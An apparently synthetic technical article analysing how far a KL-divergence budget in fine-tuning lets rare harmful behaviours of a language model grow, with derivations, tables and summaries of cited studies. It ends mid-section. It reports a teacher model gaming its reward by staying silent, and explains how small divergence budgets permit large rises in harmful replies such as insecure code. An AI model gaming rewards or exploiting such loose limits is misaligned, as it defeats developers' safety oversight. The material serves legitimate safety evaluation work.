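# How much a small divergence budget can amplify rare harmful behaviors of a pretrained model

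## Fine-tuning, divergence and rare behaviors

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, usually on far less data than the original training, to change how it responds. Developers often keep the result close to the starting model by limiting the divergence, a number that measures how far the output probabilities have moved. This limit acts as a budget, so training may change the model in any way that stays within it. The budget may allow a sharp rise in a behavior that the starting model showed only rarely, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas. How sharp the rise can be depends on how rare the behavior was, how large the budget is, and where and how the developer measures the divergence.

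### Why a behavior that never appears can still have a probability

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of token probabilities, a formula found in *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's textbook on the later stages of language-model training:

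$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model, $T$ for the number of tokens in the reply, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before token $t$.

Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that token probabilities are usually above zero, but the probability of a full sequence can be astronomically small. If every token of a 100-token reply had probability one half, that exact reply would come up about once in $10^{30}$ tries. Harmless replies can be just as improbable, so the probability of one particular reply is a poor measure of safety. It is more useful to consider the probability of a behavior, defined as a set $H$ of outputs, such as all replies that comply with a harmful request. This is the sum of the probabilities of all replies in $H$, which can be sizeable even when each one is negligible.

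The reference model is the model we measure the divergence from. The base rate, $p$, is the probability that the reference model shows the behavior. The new rate, $q$, is the same probability for the fine-tuned model, and the amplification is the ratio $q/p$.

Low but nonzero base rates are common. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the probability that a given prompt draws out a given behavior, which one can estimate by sampling many replies to the same prompt. For many prompts, this probability was above zero but below 1 percent. Some prompts that a model refuses nearly every time will yield usable instructions if repeated enough times.

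Ordinary tests easily miss such behaviors. A tester who draws $n$ independent replies sees the behavior at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With a base rate $p$ of one in a million and 1,000 replies, that probability is about 0.1 percent. Even if none of the 1,000 replies shows the behavior, the result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as 3 in 1,000.

### Pretrained, aligned and fine-tuned models

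A pretrained model has learned only to predict text. It continues a prompt in whatever way its training corpus makes likely, including harmful ways. Developers then train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which produces the aligned model. Zhao describes the usual order as pretraining, then training on curated answers, then optimization toward the answers people prefer. The fine-tuned model is the result of whichever round of training is under discussion. It may be a company's next chatbot or a customer's version of a finished one.

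The reference model can be either the pretrained or the aligned model. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is now most often a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. Safety training lowers the rate of harmful replies, so the same behavior can have a very different base rate under the pretrained and aligned models.

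The two main kinds of fine-tuning are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts together with the replies the model should give, and training raises the probability of each token in those replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training raises the probability of the replies that scored well. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two replies people prefer.

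This difference matters for rare behaviors. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes during training, so a behavior with a base rate of one in a million may never come up. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples can contain the behavior from the first step, however unlikely the model was to produce it unprompted.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outputs it is

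$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is the average log probability ratio over text sampled from $P$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. Swapping the two distributions generally changes its value, which is one reason Lambert calls "KL distance" a colloquialism.

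Reverse KL is KL(fine-tuned ‖ reference), and "KL" without further qualification means this direction. Forward KL is KL(reference ‖ fine-tuned). Suppose the reference model complies with a certain harmful request 1 percent of the time and refuses otherwise, and the fine-tuned model complies 10 percent of the time. Treating compliance and refusal as the only two outcomes gives

$$\text{reverse: } 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.01} + 0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.99} \approx 0.230 - 0.086 = 0.144 \text{ nats}$$

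$$\text{forward: } 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.10} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.90} \approx -0.023 + 0.094 = 0.071 \text{ nats}$$

Compliance has become ten times as likely, a log ratio of 2.3 nats. The reverse KL is only about a seventh of a nat, because it averages the log ratio over the fine-tuned model's replies, and one in ten of those complies.

The two directions of KL differ sharply at the extremes. If the fine-tuned model complied every time, reverse KL would be 4.6 nats, but forward KL would be infinite because the fine-tuned model would give zero probability to refusals, which make up 99 percent of the reference model's replies. If instead the reference model gave compliance a probability of exactly zero, reverse KL would be infinite for any new compliance rate above zero. More generally, Lambert explains that reverse KL is large when the new model gives substantial probability to outputs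 that are unlikely under the reference model, and forward KL is large when the new model gives very little probability to outputs that are likely under the reference model.

There are too many possible replies to sum over, so trainers estimate the divergence. They sample replies from the model in training, compute each reply's log probability under both models, and average the difference. The difference for a reply is the sum of the differences at its tokens, so 10 nats over a 200-token reply averages 0.05 nats per token. The same budget can look generous or tight depending on whether a developer quotes it per reply or per token.

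### Where a budget comes from

A divergence budget, $D$, is the largest divergence from the reference model that training may use, or does use. The most familiar source is a penalty in the training objective. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and in most accounts of RLHF, training seeks the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

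where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ a positive number that the developer chooses. The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. A large model under training can quickly find shortcuts that score well and read badly, a problem that *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) gives as the usual reason for keeping the model near its original state.

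At $\beta = 0.05$, a change that adds one nat of divergence is worth making only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.05. This doesn't cap the total divergence, which depends on how much reward is available. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, saw this when they trained a language model with a fixed penalty. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that kept the model from learning anything. An older remedy adjusts $\beta$ during training. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes the controller from the first work on RLHF for language models, which raised $\beta$ whenever the measured KL was above a target and lowered it whenever the KL was below, by at most 2 percent per update. Runs with different random seeds then ended up at about the same divergence.

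By default, supervised fine-tuning has no term that penalizes divergence from the reference model. Its loss amounts to a forward KL between the training examples and the model, so minimizing it pulls the model toward the examples even if that takes it far from the reference model. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) covers a variant that adds $\beta$ times the reverse KL from the reference model to the ordinary loss. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives plain supervised fine-tuning, with no explicit limit on drift.

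A hard constraint fixes $D$ in advance. Cohen and colleagues gave up on the fixed penalty and built a model whose architecture guarantees that the KL for a whole conversation never exceeds a budget they set. They used budgets of 10 and 20 nats for conversations of 256 tokens. This is stricter than industry practice, as they note, and it makes their experiments unusually easy to interpret.

Early stopping has a similar effect and is simpler. The developer plots the KL divergence during training and keeps the last checkpoint below some limit. Many developers already monitor this, since a very large KL usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

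A budget can also arise without anyone choosing it. A short run with a small learning rate limits how far the model moves, and $D$ is then the divergence measured afterwards. Reinforcement learning seems to tend toward small movements even without a penalty. Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that, among the many models that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to arrive at one close in KL to the starting point.

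Training without a set divergence budget is becoming more common. According to Lambert's lecture, the 2026 recipe for GLM-5 drops the KL penalty to speed up learning, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's group tried a small penalty when training an agent that works in a computer terminal, but left it out because it lowered the reward, even though it made training collapses less severe. Any claim about how close models like these are to their starting models has to be based on measurement.

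### The intuition, and the question

The case for limiting KL rests on the intuition that if the reference model almost never does something, a model close to it will almost never do it either. Cohen and colleagues state this intuition before they challenge it, and it is partly right. A behavior with a base rate of exactly zero stays at zero under any finite KL budget. A limit on total variation distance doesn't guarantee this, because total variation measures differences in probability instead of ratios. Moving 1 percent of a model's replies to something the reference model would never write adds no more distance than moving them to something ordinary.

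Language models seldom assign exact zeros, however, and the intuition is less reliable for a small positive base rate. In the experiment with hard budgets, the reference model was the pretrained version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model. The fine-tuned model played a teacher in conversation with a student and received a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student fell silent too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, a safe score the teacher could collect repeatedly. With 10 nats, the teacher also shifted toward silence but could not maintain it as reliably.

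Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. The evidence is thin, with three runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. Silence is also hardly dangerous. Still, training within a modest budget produced behavior that few people would have expected from a model "close" to the original.

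The base rate $p$ and the budget $D$ determine the highest value that the new rate $q$ can reach. This maximum holds for any training that stays within the budget, but a particular reward or dataset may not push the model that far.

The ceiling matters because people use these models at such a large scale. Jones and colleagues observe that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions of requests a day. ChatGPT users alone sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, when the service had some 700 million weekly users. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry, cited in IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

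At the 2025 volume, a harmful reply to one message in 10 million would mean 250 such replies a day. A hundredfold amplification would raise that to 25,000. Large-scale testing only partly helps. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had unreleased OpenAI models answer prompts from real conversations. They caution that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. After a hundredfold amplification, the same simulation would turn up about ten cases if it were rerun on the fine-tuned model. A test of 1,000 replies would still miss the behavior 99 times out of 100.

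## The largest increase a budget allows

The highest possible new rate $q$ depends only on the base rate $p$ and the budget $D$, not on the reward, the training method or the size of the model. In the derivation, which covers one prompt at a time, $P$ is the reference model's distribution over replies and $Q$ is the fine-tuned model's.

### Deriving the bound

Sort every possible reply into two classes: the set $H$, which shows the behavior, and its complement $\bar H$, which does not. The fine-tuned model gives a reply $y$ in $H$ the probability $q\,Q(y \mid H)$, which is the chance of landing in $H$ times the chance of that particular reply among all replies in $H$. The reference model gives it $p\,P(y \mid H)$. The log ratio of the two is therefore a sum:

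$$\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} = \ln\frac{q}{p} + \ln\frac{Q(y \mid H)}{P(y \mid H)}$$

Replies outside $H$ follow the same pattern, with $1-q$ and $1-p$ in place of $q$ and $p$. Averaging over the fine-tuned model's replies gives the chain rule for KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = d(q \,\|\, p) + q\,K_H + (1-q)\,K_{\bar H}$$

$$d(q \,\|\, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Here $d(q\|p)$ is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one landing heads with probability $q$ and the other with probability $p$. It is the part of the total divergence that comes from changing how often the behavior occurs. $K_H$ is the KL divergence between the two models' replies within $H$, and $K_{\bar H}$ is the same quantity outside $H$. Together they make up the within-class part, which comes from changing which harmful or harmless replies the model writes. A KL divergence is never negative, so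 any training run that raises the behavior's probability from $p$ to $q$ uses at least $d(q\|p)$ nats.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to solve math problems, gets the same bound without the algebra. It uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that discarding the same information from two distributions cannot increase the KL between them. Here, all that is kept is whether a reply is in $H$, which reduces each model's distribution over replies to a distribution over two outcomes.

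The model that raises the probability of $H$ from $p$ to $q$ with the smallest divergence reaches the bound exactly. It multiplies the probability of every reply in $H$ by $q/p$ and of every other reply by $(1-q)/(1-p)$, so both within-class terms are zero. Raising a one-in-a-million behavior to 1 percent this way makes each harmful reply 10,000 times more likely and each harmless reply about 1 percent less likely. The other 99 percent of the model's replies have the same distribution as the reference model's harmless replies.

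When $q = 1$, the required KL divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that among all models that always show a behavior, the closest to the reference model is the reference model conditioned on that behavior. Sampling replies from the reference model until one falls in $H$ produces this conditioned model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this procedure rewind-and-repeat and shows that its KL divergence is exactly $\ln(1/p)$. The procedure needs $1/p$ tries on average, so a one-in-a-million behavior takes an average of a million tries, but the KL divergence is only 13.8 nats.

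Training with a KL penalty instead of a fixed budget leads to the same family of models. Suppose the reward is 1 for a reply in $H$ and 0 otherwise. Dymetman's formulas show that the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the behavior by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. With a base rate of one in a million, $\beta = 0.1$ gives a new rate of 2.2 percent and uses 0.19 nats. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 gives 99.8 percent and uses 13.8 nats. The new rate is about 50 percent when $\beta = 1/\ln(1/p)$, here 0.072, so a developer who doesn't know the base rate cannot tell whether a given coefficient is above or below this value.

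### How much each nat allows

The table lists how many nats a model needs to reach each of three new rates, and the highest rate it can reach with a budget of one nat.

| Base rate | Nats to reach 1% | Nats to reach 50% | Nats to reach 100% | Highest rate with 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 22% |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 9.7 | 20.7 | 5.9% |

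A divergence of about 0.08 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million behavior 10,000 times more likely, raising its rate to one in a hundred. Each harmful reply has a log ratio of $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.2$, but only one reply in a hundred is harmful, so these replies add just 0.092 to the average. The harmless replies have become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.010. When the new rate $q$ is small but well above the base rate $p$, the divergence is roughly $q\,(\ln(q/p) - 1)$. It grows nearly in proportion to the new rate, but only logarithmically as the base rate shrinks.

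Rarity therefore gives little protection. Making a behavior 1,000 times rarer adds 6.9 nats to the divergence needed to make it certain, but only 0.07 nats to the divergence needed for a 1 percent rate. With a budget of one nat, a behavior that starts a million times rarer ends up less than four times rarer. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) studies the same equation to determine how much a classifier's error rate can grow when the data shift. It shows that for a fixed budget $D$, the highest reachable rate approaches $D/\ln(1/p)$ as the base rate $p$ approaches zero. This approximation is too low at practical values. For one nat and a base rate of one in a million, it gives 7.2 percent, while the exact rate is 9.5 percent. Some other divergences limit the growth of rare events far more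 tightly.

Cohen and colleagues gave their conversational teacher budgets of 10 and 20 nats, which look large by this measure. A budget of 10 nats can amplify a behavior by at most a factor of 22,000 if the behavior must become certain. If it only has to become common, 10 nats can raise a one-in-a-million behavior to 76 percent and a one-in-a-billion behavior to 52 percent, which is more than 500 million times its original probability. Twenty nats can raise the one-in-a-billion behavior to 97 percent.

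A small budget can make even one exact piece of text far more likely, such as the earlier example of a 100-token reply that comes up about once in $10^{30}$ tries. Producing it 1 percent of the time requires a divergence of only 0.64 nats, compared with 69 nats for producing it every time.

How safe a budget looks depends on what rate of harmful behavior one worries about. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the KL divergence between two biased coins to calculate when pressure could push an aligned model's usual choice below 50 percent. It concludes that strong alignment becomes "effectively irreversible when deviation budgets are small." This is reasonable if the worry is that the alternative becomes the majority choice, since raising a one-in-a-million alternative to 50 percent takes 6.2 nats, a substantial change to a single reply. But a company whose model complies with 1 percent of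 requests for weapon instructions already has a serious problem, and raising the rate from one in a million to 1 percent takes 75 times less divergence.

Smaller increases require even less divergence. Making a one-in-10-million behavior a hundred times more common can take as little as 0.00004 nats, and a test of 1,000 replies would almost always miss the change. An estimate of KL from the same replies would usually miss it too. If none of them shows the behavior, every log ratio for the lowest-divergence model with this increase is about −0.00001, so the estimated divergence is essentially zero.

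### Why training may use more than the minimum

The bound is a maximum, and a given run may stay far below it. A run can use its whole budget changing tone, length or formatting and leave the behavior as rare as before. A run that amplifies the behavior usually also changes which replies the model writes among those that show the behavior and among those that don't, and this uses up part of the budget.

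Dymetman argues that reinforcement learning is prone to this waste. To minimize divergence, a model has to raise the probability of every reply in $H$ by the same factor, which takes coordinated changes at every point where the text could branch. Memorizing a few high-scoring replies is much easier. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence earns a reward if its first and last tokens match, which happens about 35 percent of the time under the reference model. The trained model can look back only one token, so it cannot represent the lowest-divergence solution. Nine sequences earn the reward, but as the penalty weakens, the model first puts 97 percent of its probability on the three that repeat a single token, and then 97 percent on one of those three.

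In a real language model, such a collapse can add a lot of divergence. A model that always gives the same 100-token reply from the example above uses 69 nats, while a model that always shows a one-in-a-million behavior in its natural variety uses only 13.8. A budget between those two values allows only the second model. Collapsing adds much less divergence at low rates, as the 0.64 nats for a 1 percent rate shows.

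Some researchers want a model close to the one that achieves a given increase with the least divergence. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model does something very rare by changing its weights until the event is common, counting how often it happens, and correcting for the known change in probability. The correction is reliable only if the altered model raises the probabilities of all the ways the event can happen by similar factors. They therefore penalize reverse KL, and they derive a decomposition of it in the same form as the one above. If the penalty is too strong, the event hardly ever appears, while a penalty that is too weak lets the model concentrate on a few ways of producing the event, which makes the estimates far too low.

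Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. Most of the events were a particular token appearing somewhere in the output, and the rarest had a base rate of one in a billion. They calculate that seeing an event that rare reliably in 512 samples requires amplifying its probability more than a million times. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for training. Ordinary changes to a model's weights can therefore achieve amplification on this scale, at least for simple events and with an optimizer aimed directly at them.

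An existence theorem by Cohen and colleagues supports the same conclusion for more complex behavior. It concerns an idealized model that imitates people and has just encountered an event unprecedented in its data. Another model that pursues a given goal almost optimally always exists nearby in KL divergence. The distance between the two models depends on how briefly one can describe the goal and the event, and it is no larger when the people imitated behave well. The theorem doesn't establish whether training produces such models.

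### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a useful test case because we can calculate its effect on a behavior exactly. The developer draws $n$ replies from the reference model and keeps the one that scores highest. This changes the distribution of replies without any training, though developers sometimes fine-tune a model on the selected replies.

The literature long gave the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model as

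$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by replacing each reply's score with its rank $u$, the fraction of the reference model's replies that score no higher. If no replies tie, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws then has density $n u^{n-1}$, a result that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives for general output spaces. The log ratio of this density to the uniform one is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$. The average of $\ln u$ for the winning reply is $-1/n$, so averaging the log ratio gives the formula.

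Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scored higher than the other. As $n$ grows, best-of-n almost always picks the higher-scored output and the true KL levels off at $\ln 2 = 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when each reply is so improbable that drawing the same one twice is unlikely, which is often true of long, open-ended replies but not of short factual answers. They proved that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely reply. When they tested Google's Gemma 9B model on the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above the true value at around $n = 20$. Later work such as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) states the formula as an upper bound.

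The error is much larger when the score does nothing except mark the behavior, with 1 for replies in $H$ and 0 for the rest. Nearly all the draws then tie. If the developer breaks ties at random, the result is exactly the cheapest model for its new rate, $q = 1-(1-p)^n$, because the selection never favors one harmful reply over another or one harmless reply over another. For a base rate of one in a million:

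| Replies drawn | New rate | True KL (nats) | Usual formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.0059 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.082 | 8.2 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 8.1 | 12.8 |

At $n = 1{,}000$, the formula overestimates the divergence needed by a factor of 1,000. It gives 5.9 nats for a thousandfold amplification, when 0.0059 nats is enough.

Suppose the score ranks all replies without ties and puts every harmful reply at the top. The new rate at $n = 1{,}000$ is again 0.1 percent, but the KL is now 5.9 nats. Almost all of this divergence is within the harmless class, because the procedure picks the highest-ranked harmless replies in the other 99.9 percent of cases. If the score instead puts every harmful reply at the bottom, the developer gets one only when all 1,000 draws are harmful, which effectively never happens, yet the KL is still 5.9 nats.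 A KL of 5.9 nats is therefore compatible with both a thousandfold increase in the behavior and its near disappearance.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the change in a behavior's rate under best-of-n equals $n$ times the covariance, under the reference model, between the behavior and $u^{n-1}$. Here $u$ is the reply's reward quantile. For large $n$, $u^{n-1}$ is negligible for all but the top-ranked replies, so the behavior becomes more common if it is overrepresented among those replies and less common if it is underrepresented. The paper studies sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem applies to any behavior one can check for.

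Best-of-n also can't amplify a behavior by more than a factor of $n$, whatever the score, because the selected reply can be harmful only if at least one of the $n$ draws is. A KL budget alone doesn't impose this limit. Best-of-1,000 could raise a one-in-a-million behavior to at most 0.1 percent, while fine-tuning with the same KL, about 5.9 nats, could raise it to 48 percent. Their worst cases therefore differ by a factor of nearly 500.

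The KL can also stay nearly flat while a rare output becomes much more likely. Beirami and colleagues plot an example with five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The KL soon levels off near 1.4 nats, as the second-best output comes to be selected almost every time, and rises steeply only when $n$ reaches the thousands. By $n = 100$, the rare output is already about 100 times more likely, which has added only 0.02 nats to the KL.

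### Testing the relationship on a real model

The bound is a theorem, so it doesn't need experimental confirmation, but experiments can show whether real language models come near it or whether the within-class divergence is so large that the bound is of little practical use. The most direct evidence comes from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), which studied how often the open-weight model Qwen3-8B writes insecure code.

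In the main example from Reichherzer and colleagues, the model completes a function that compares two secret tokens. The secure completion calls a library function that always takes the same time, while the failure uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to prefer the secure version and then reversed the change. At each token, they subtracted the fine-tuned model's log probabilities from the original model's, multiplied the difference by a number $\alpha$, and added the result to the original log probabilities. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model and $\alpha = 0$ gives the original. Raising $\alpha$ above 0 moves the model further from the fine-tuned one until the failure becomes common.

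The reference model here is Qwen3-8B before the security training. The divergence at each $\alpha$ comes from the token probabilities alone, so nobody has to check whether the code is secure. Reichherzer and colleagues split this divergence in the same way as above and then, as an approximation, dropped the within-class terms. If the approximation were exact, the KL would stop rising once every reply was a failure, at a plateau of $\ln(1/p)$, and one could read off the base rate without labeling a single reply. The actual plateau is

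$$D_{\max} = \ln\frac{1}{p} + K_H$$

where $K_H$ is the remaining difference between the amplified model's failures and the original model's failures. Reading the base rate directly from the plateau therefore gives an answer that is too low by a factor of $e^{K_H}$. A within-class difference of 1.1 nats would make it too low by a factor of three.

The curve's shape is more informative than its height. From 128 unlabeled replies at each $\alpha$, they calculated what the failure rate would be if $d(q\|p)$ were the whole divergence, using the plateau to set the scale. They then looked for the range where the logarithm of this rate rises linearly with $\alpha$. In the token-comparison example, this gave $\alpha$ between 3.0 and 4.5, the same range they had earlier chosen by eye from labeled data.

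They also compared six adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of the same Qwen3-8B. Three were trained toward the secure completion and three toward the failure. Their failure rates follow six different curves when plotted against $\alpha$, but the curves roughly coincide when plotted against KL, with no rescaling, over about four orders of magnitude in failure rate. The bound doesn't imply this agreement, because it sets only a ceiling and the six curves could lie anywhere below it. The agreement suggests that the adapters had similar within-class KL at each failure rate, so that for this prompt total KL came close to determining how often the model failed. The curves would also coincide if all six adapters had the same nonzero within-class KL, so the shared curve may lie below the ceiling.

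The full method uses KL only to choose a single value of $\alpha$. Reichherzer and colleagues then label 1,024 replies at that value, count the failures, and work out from the token probabilities how quickly the failure rate changes with $\alpha$. They extend that slope downward on a logarithmic scale to estimate the rates of the original and fine-tuned models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of replies for one rate. The close agreement is good evidence for the extrapolation, but it tests the KL relationship only indirectly.

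The hardest cases were whole functions, where code can be insecure in several ways. One estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. In a task that converts files from one data format to another, the fine-tuned models mostly failed by loading the file safely but not catching an error that a malicious file would trigger. The amplified model rarely or never wrote code with this flaw. Amplifying the set $H$ had mainly amplified other members of $H$. The same could happen with harmful replies, and a rise in their overall rate would then give little evidence of which kinds of harm had become more common.

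All the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The single expressions were at most 48 tokens long, and completions in the file-conversion task had a median length of 50 tokens. Reichherzer and colleagues warn that within-class changes could distort the relationship in longer replies, where two texts can differ in many more ways. The six adapters were also trained directly to cause or prevent the failure. When a model is fine-tuned for an unrelated purpose, most of the divergence may come from changes to other behaviors, and the KL then gives only an upper limit on how much the failure could increase.

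## How the answer depends on what is measured, and where

The ceiling in the last section applies to reverse KL, summed over whole replies to a single prompt. Developers often report other measures, such as forward KL, an average per token, an average over many prompts, or the divergence at a single token. Depending on the measure, a limit of 0.1 can keep a one-in-a-million behavior almost as rare as before or allow it in a tenth of all replies.

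### Five measures of the same change

Suppose the base rate is one in a million and a developer limits one of five divergences to 0.1. For each divergence, we can calculate the highest possible new rate as in the last section, by considering only whether a reply is in $H$.

For reverse KL, $d(q\|p)$ reaches 0.1 at a new rate of about 1.2 percent, which is 12,000 times the base rate.

Forward KL averages over the reference model's replies instead of the fine-tuned model's:

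$$d(p\|q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \approx -\ln(1-q)$$

Only one in a million of the reference model's replies shows the behavior, so the first term is negligible. The remaining term, about $-\ln(1-q)$, comes from the slight drop in the probability of harmless replies. Setting it to 0.1 gives a new rate of $1-e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5 percent.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |Q(y)-P(y)|$. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of replies. The behavior is one such set, so $q$ can be at most $p + 0.1$, or about 10 percent.

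The chi-squared divergence squares each difference and divides it by the reference model's probability:

$$\chi^2(Q\|P) = \sum_y \frac{(Q(y)-P(y))^2}{P(y)}, \qquad \text{or } \frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)} \text{ for two outcomes}$$

At a limit of 0.1, $q-p$ is about $\sqrt{0.1\,p} = 0.0003$, so the new rate is 0.03 percent.

The last measure is the largest log probability ratio of any reply, $\max_y \ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$. If it is at most 0.1, no single reply becomes more than $e^{0.1}$ times as likely. The same limit applies to any set of replies, so the rate of a harmful behavior is at most about 1.1 times its base rate.

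| Measure | Highest new rate with a limit of 0.1 | Value when the rate rises from one in a million to 1% | Highest new rate if the limit just lets a common behavior go from 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1.2% | 0.082 | 0.29% |
| Forward KL | 9.5% | 0.010 | 2.0% |
| Total variation | 10% | 0.010 | 10% |
| Chi-squared | 0.03% | 100 | 0.02% |
| Largest log ratio | 1.1 times the base rate | 9.2 | 1.2 times the base rate |

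A limit of 0.1 represents a different amount of change in each row. Total variation cannot exceed 1, while the other four measures have no maximum. The same rise from the base rate to 1 percent measures 0.01 in total variation and 100 in chi-squared. For a fairer comparison, the last column sets each limit to the value that lets an ordinary behavior rise from 50 to 60 percent. These limits are 0.02 for either direction of KL, 0.1 for total variation, 0.04 for chi-squared and 0.18 for the largest log ratio. The order of the measures stays the same, and the highest new rate still ranges from 1.2 times the base rate under the largest log ratio to 100,000 times under total variation.

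The results differ because the measures give different weights to replies that have become much more likely. When the behavior rises to 1 percent, each harmful reply is 10,000 times as likely as before. Chi-squared is the average of this ratio over the fine-tuned model's replies, minus one, so 1 percent of replies with a ratio of 10,000 contribute 100. Reverse KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, so the same replies contribute 0.09. Forward KL and total variation are almost unaffected by the ratio.

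A lower starting rate reduces the highest rate a behavior can reach under some limits but not others. If the behavior starts at one in a billion instead of one in a million, the highest rate stays the same under a limit of 0.1 on forward KL or total variation. Under the same limit on reverse KL, it falls from 1.2 to 0.68 percent. It falls by a factor of about 32 under a chi-squared limit, and by the full factor of 1,000 under a cap on the largest log ratio.

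A limit on forward KL is looser than the same limit on reverse KL over almost the whole range of new rates. The two divergences are equal when $q = 1-p$, where $p$ is the behavior's original rate and $q$ is its new rate. For a one-in-a-million behavior, forward KL is smaller until the new rate reaches 99.9999 percent. A developer who mistakes a forward KL for a reverse KL will therefore underestimate how far a rare behavior could have risen.

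The stricter measures also restrict harmless changes. If a model goes from opening 10 percent of its replies with a greeting to opening half of them that way, each of those replies becomes about five times as likely. The largest log ratio is then at least 1.6, far above a limit of 0.1. Training methods built on such measures have to allow harmless changes like this while still restraining rare harmful behaviors.

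### Why Pinsker's inequality is too loose for rare events

Textbooks usually convert a KL divergence into a limit on probabilities with Pinsker's inequality:

$$|q-p| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$$

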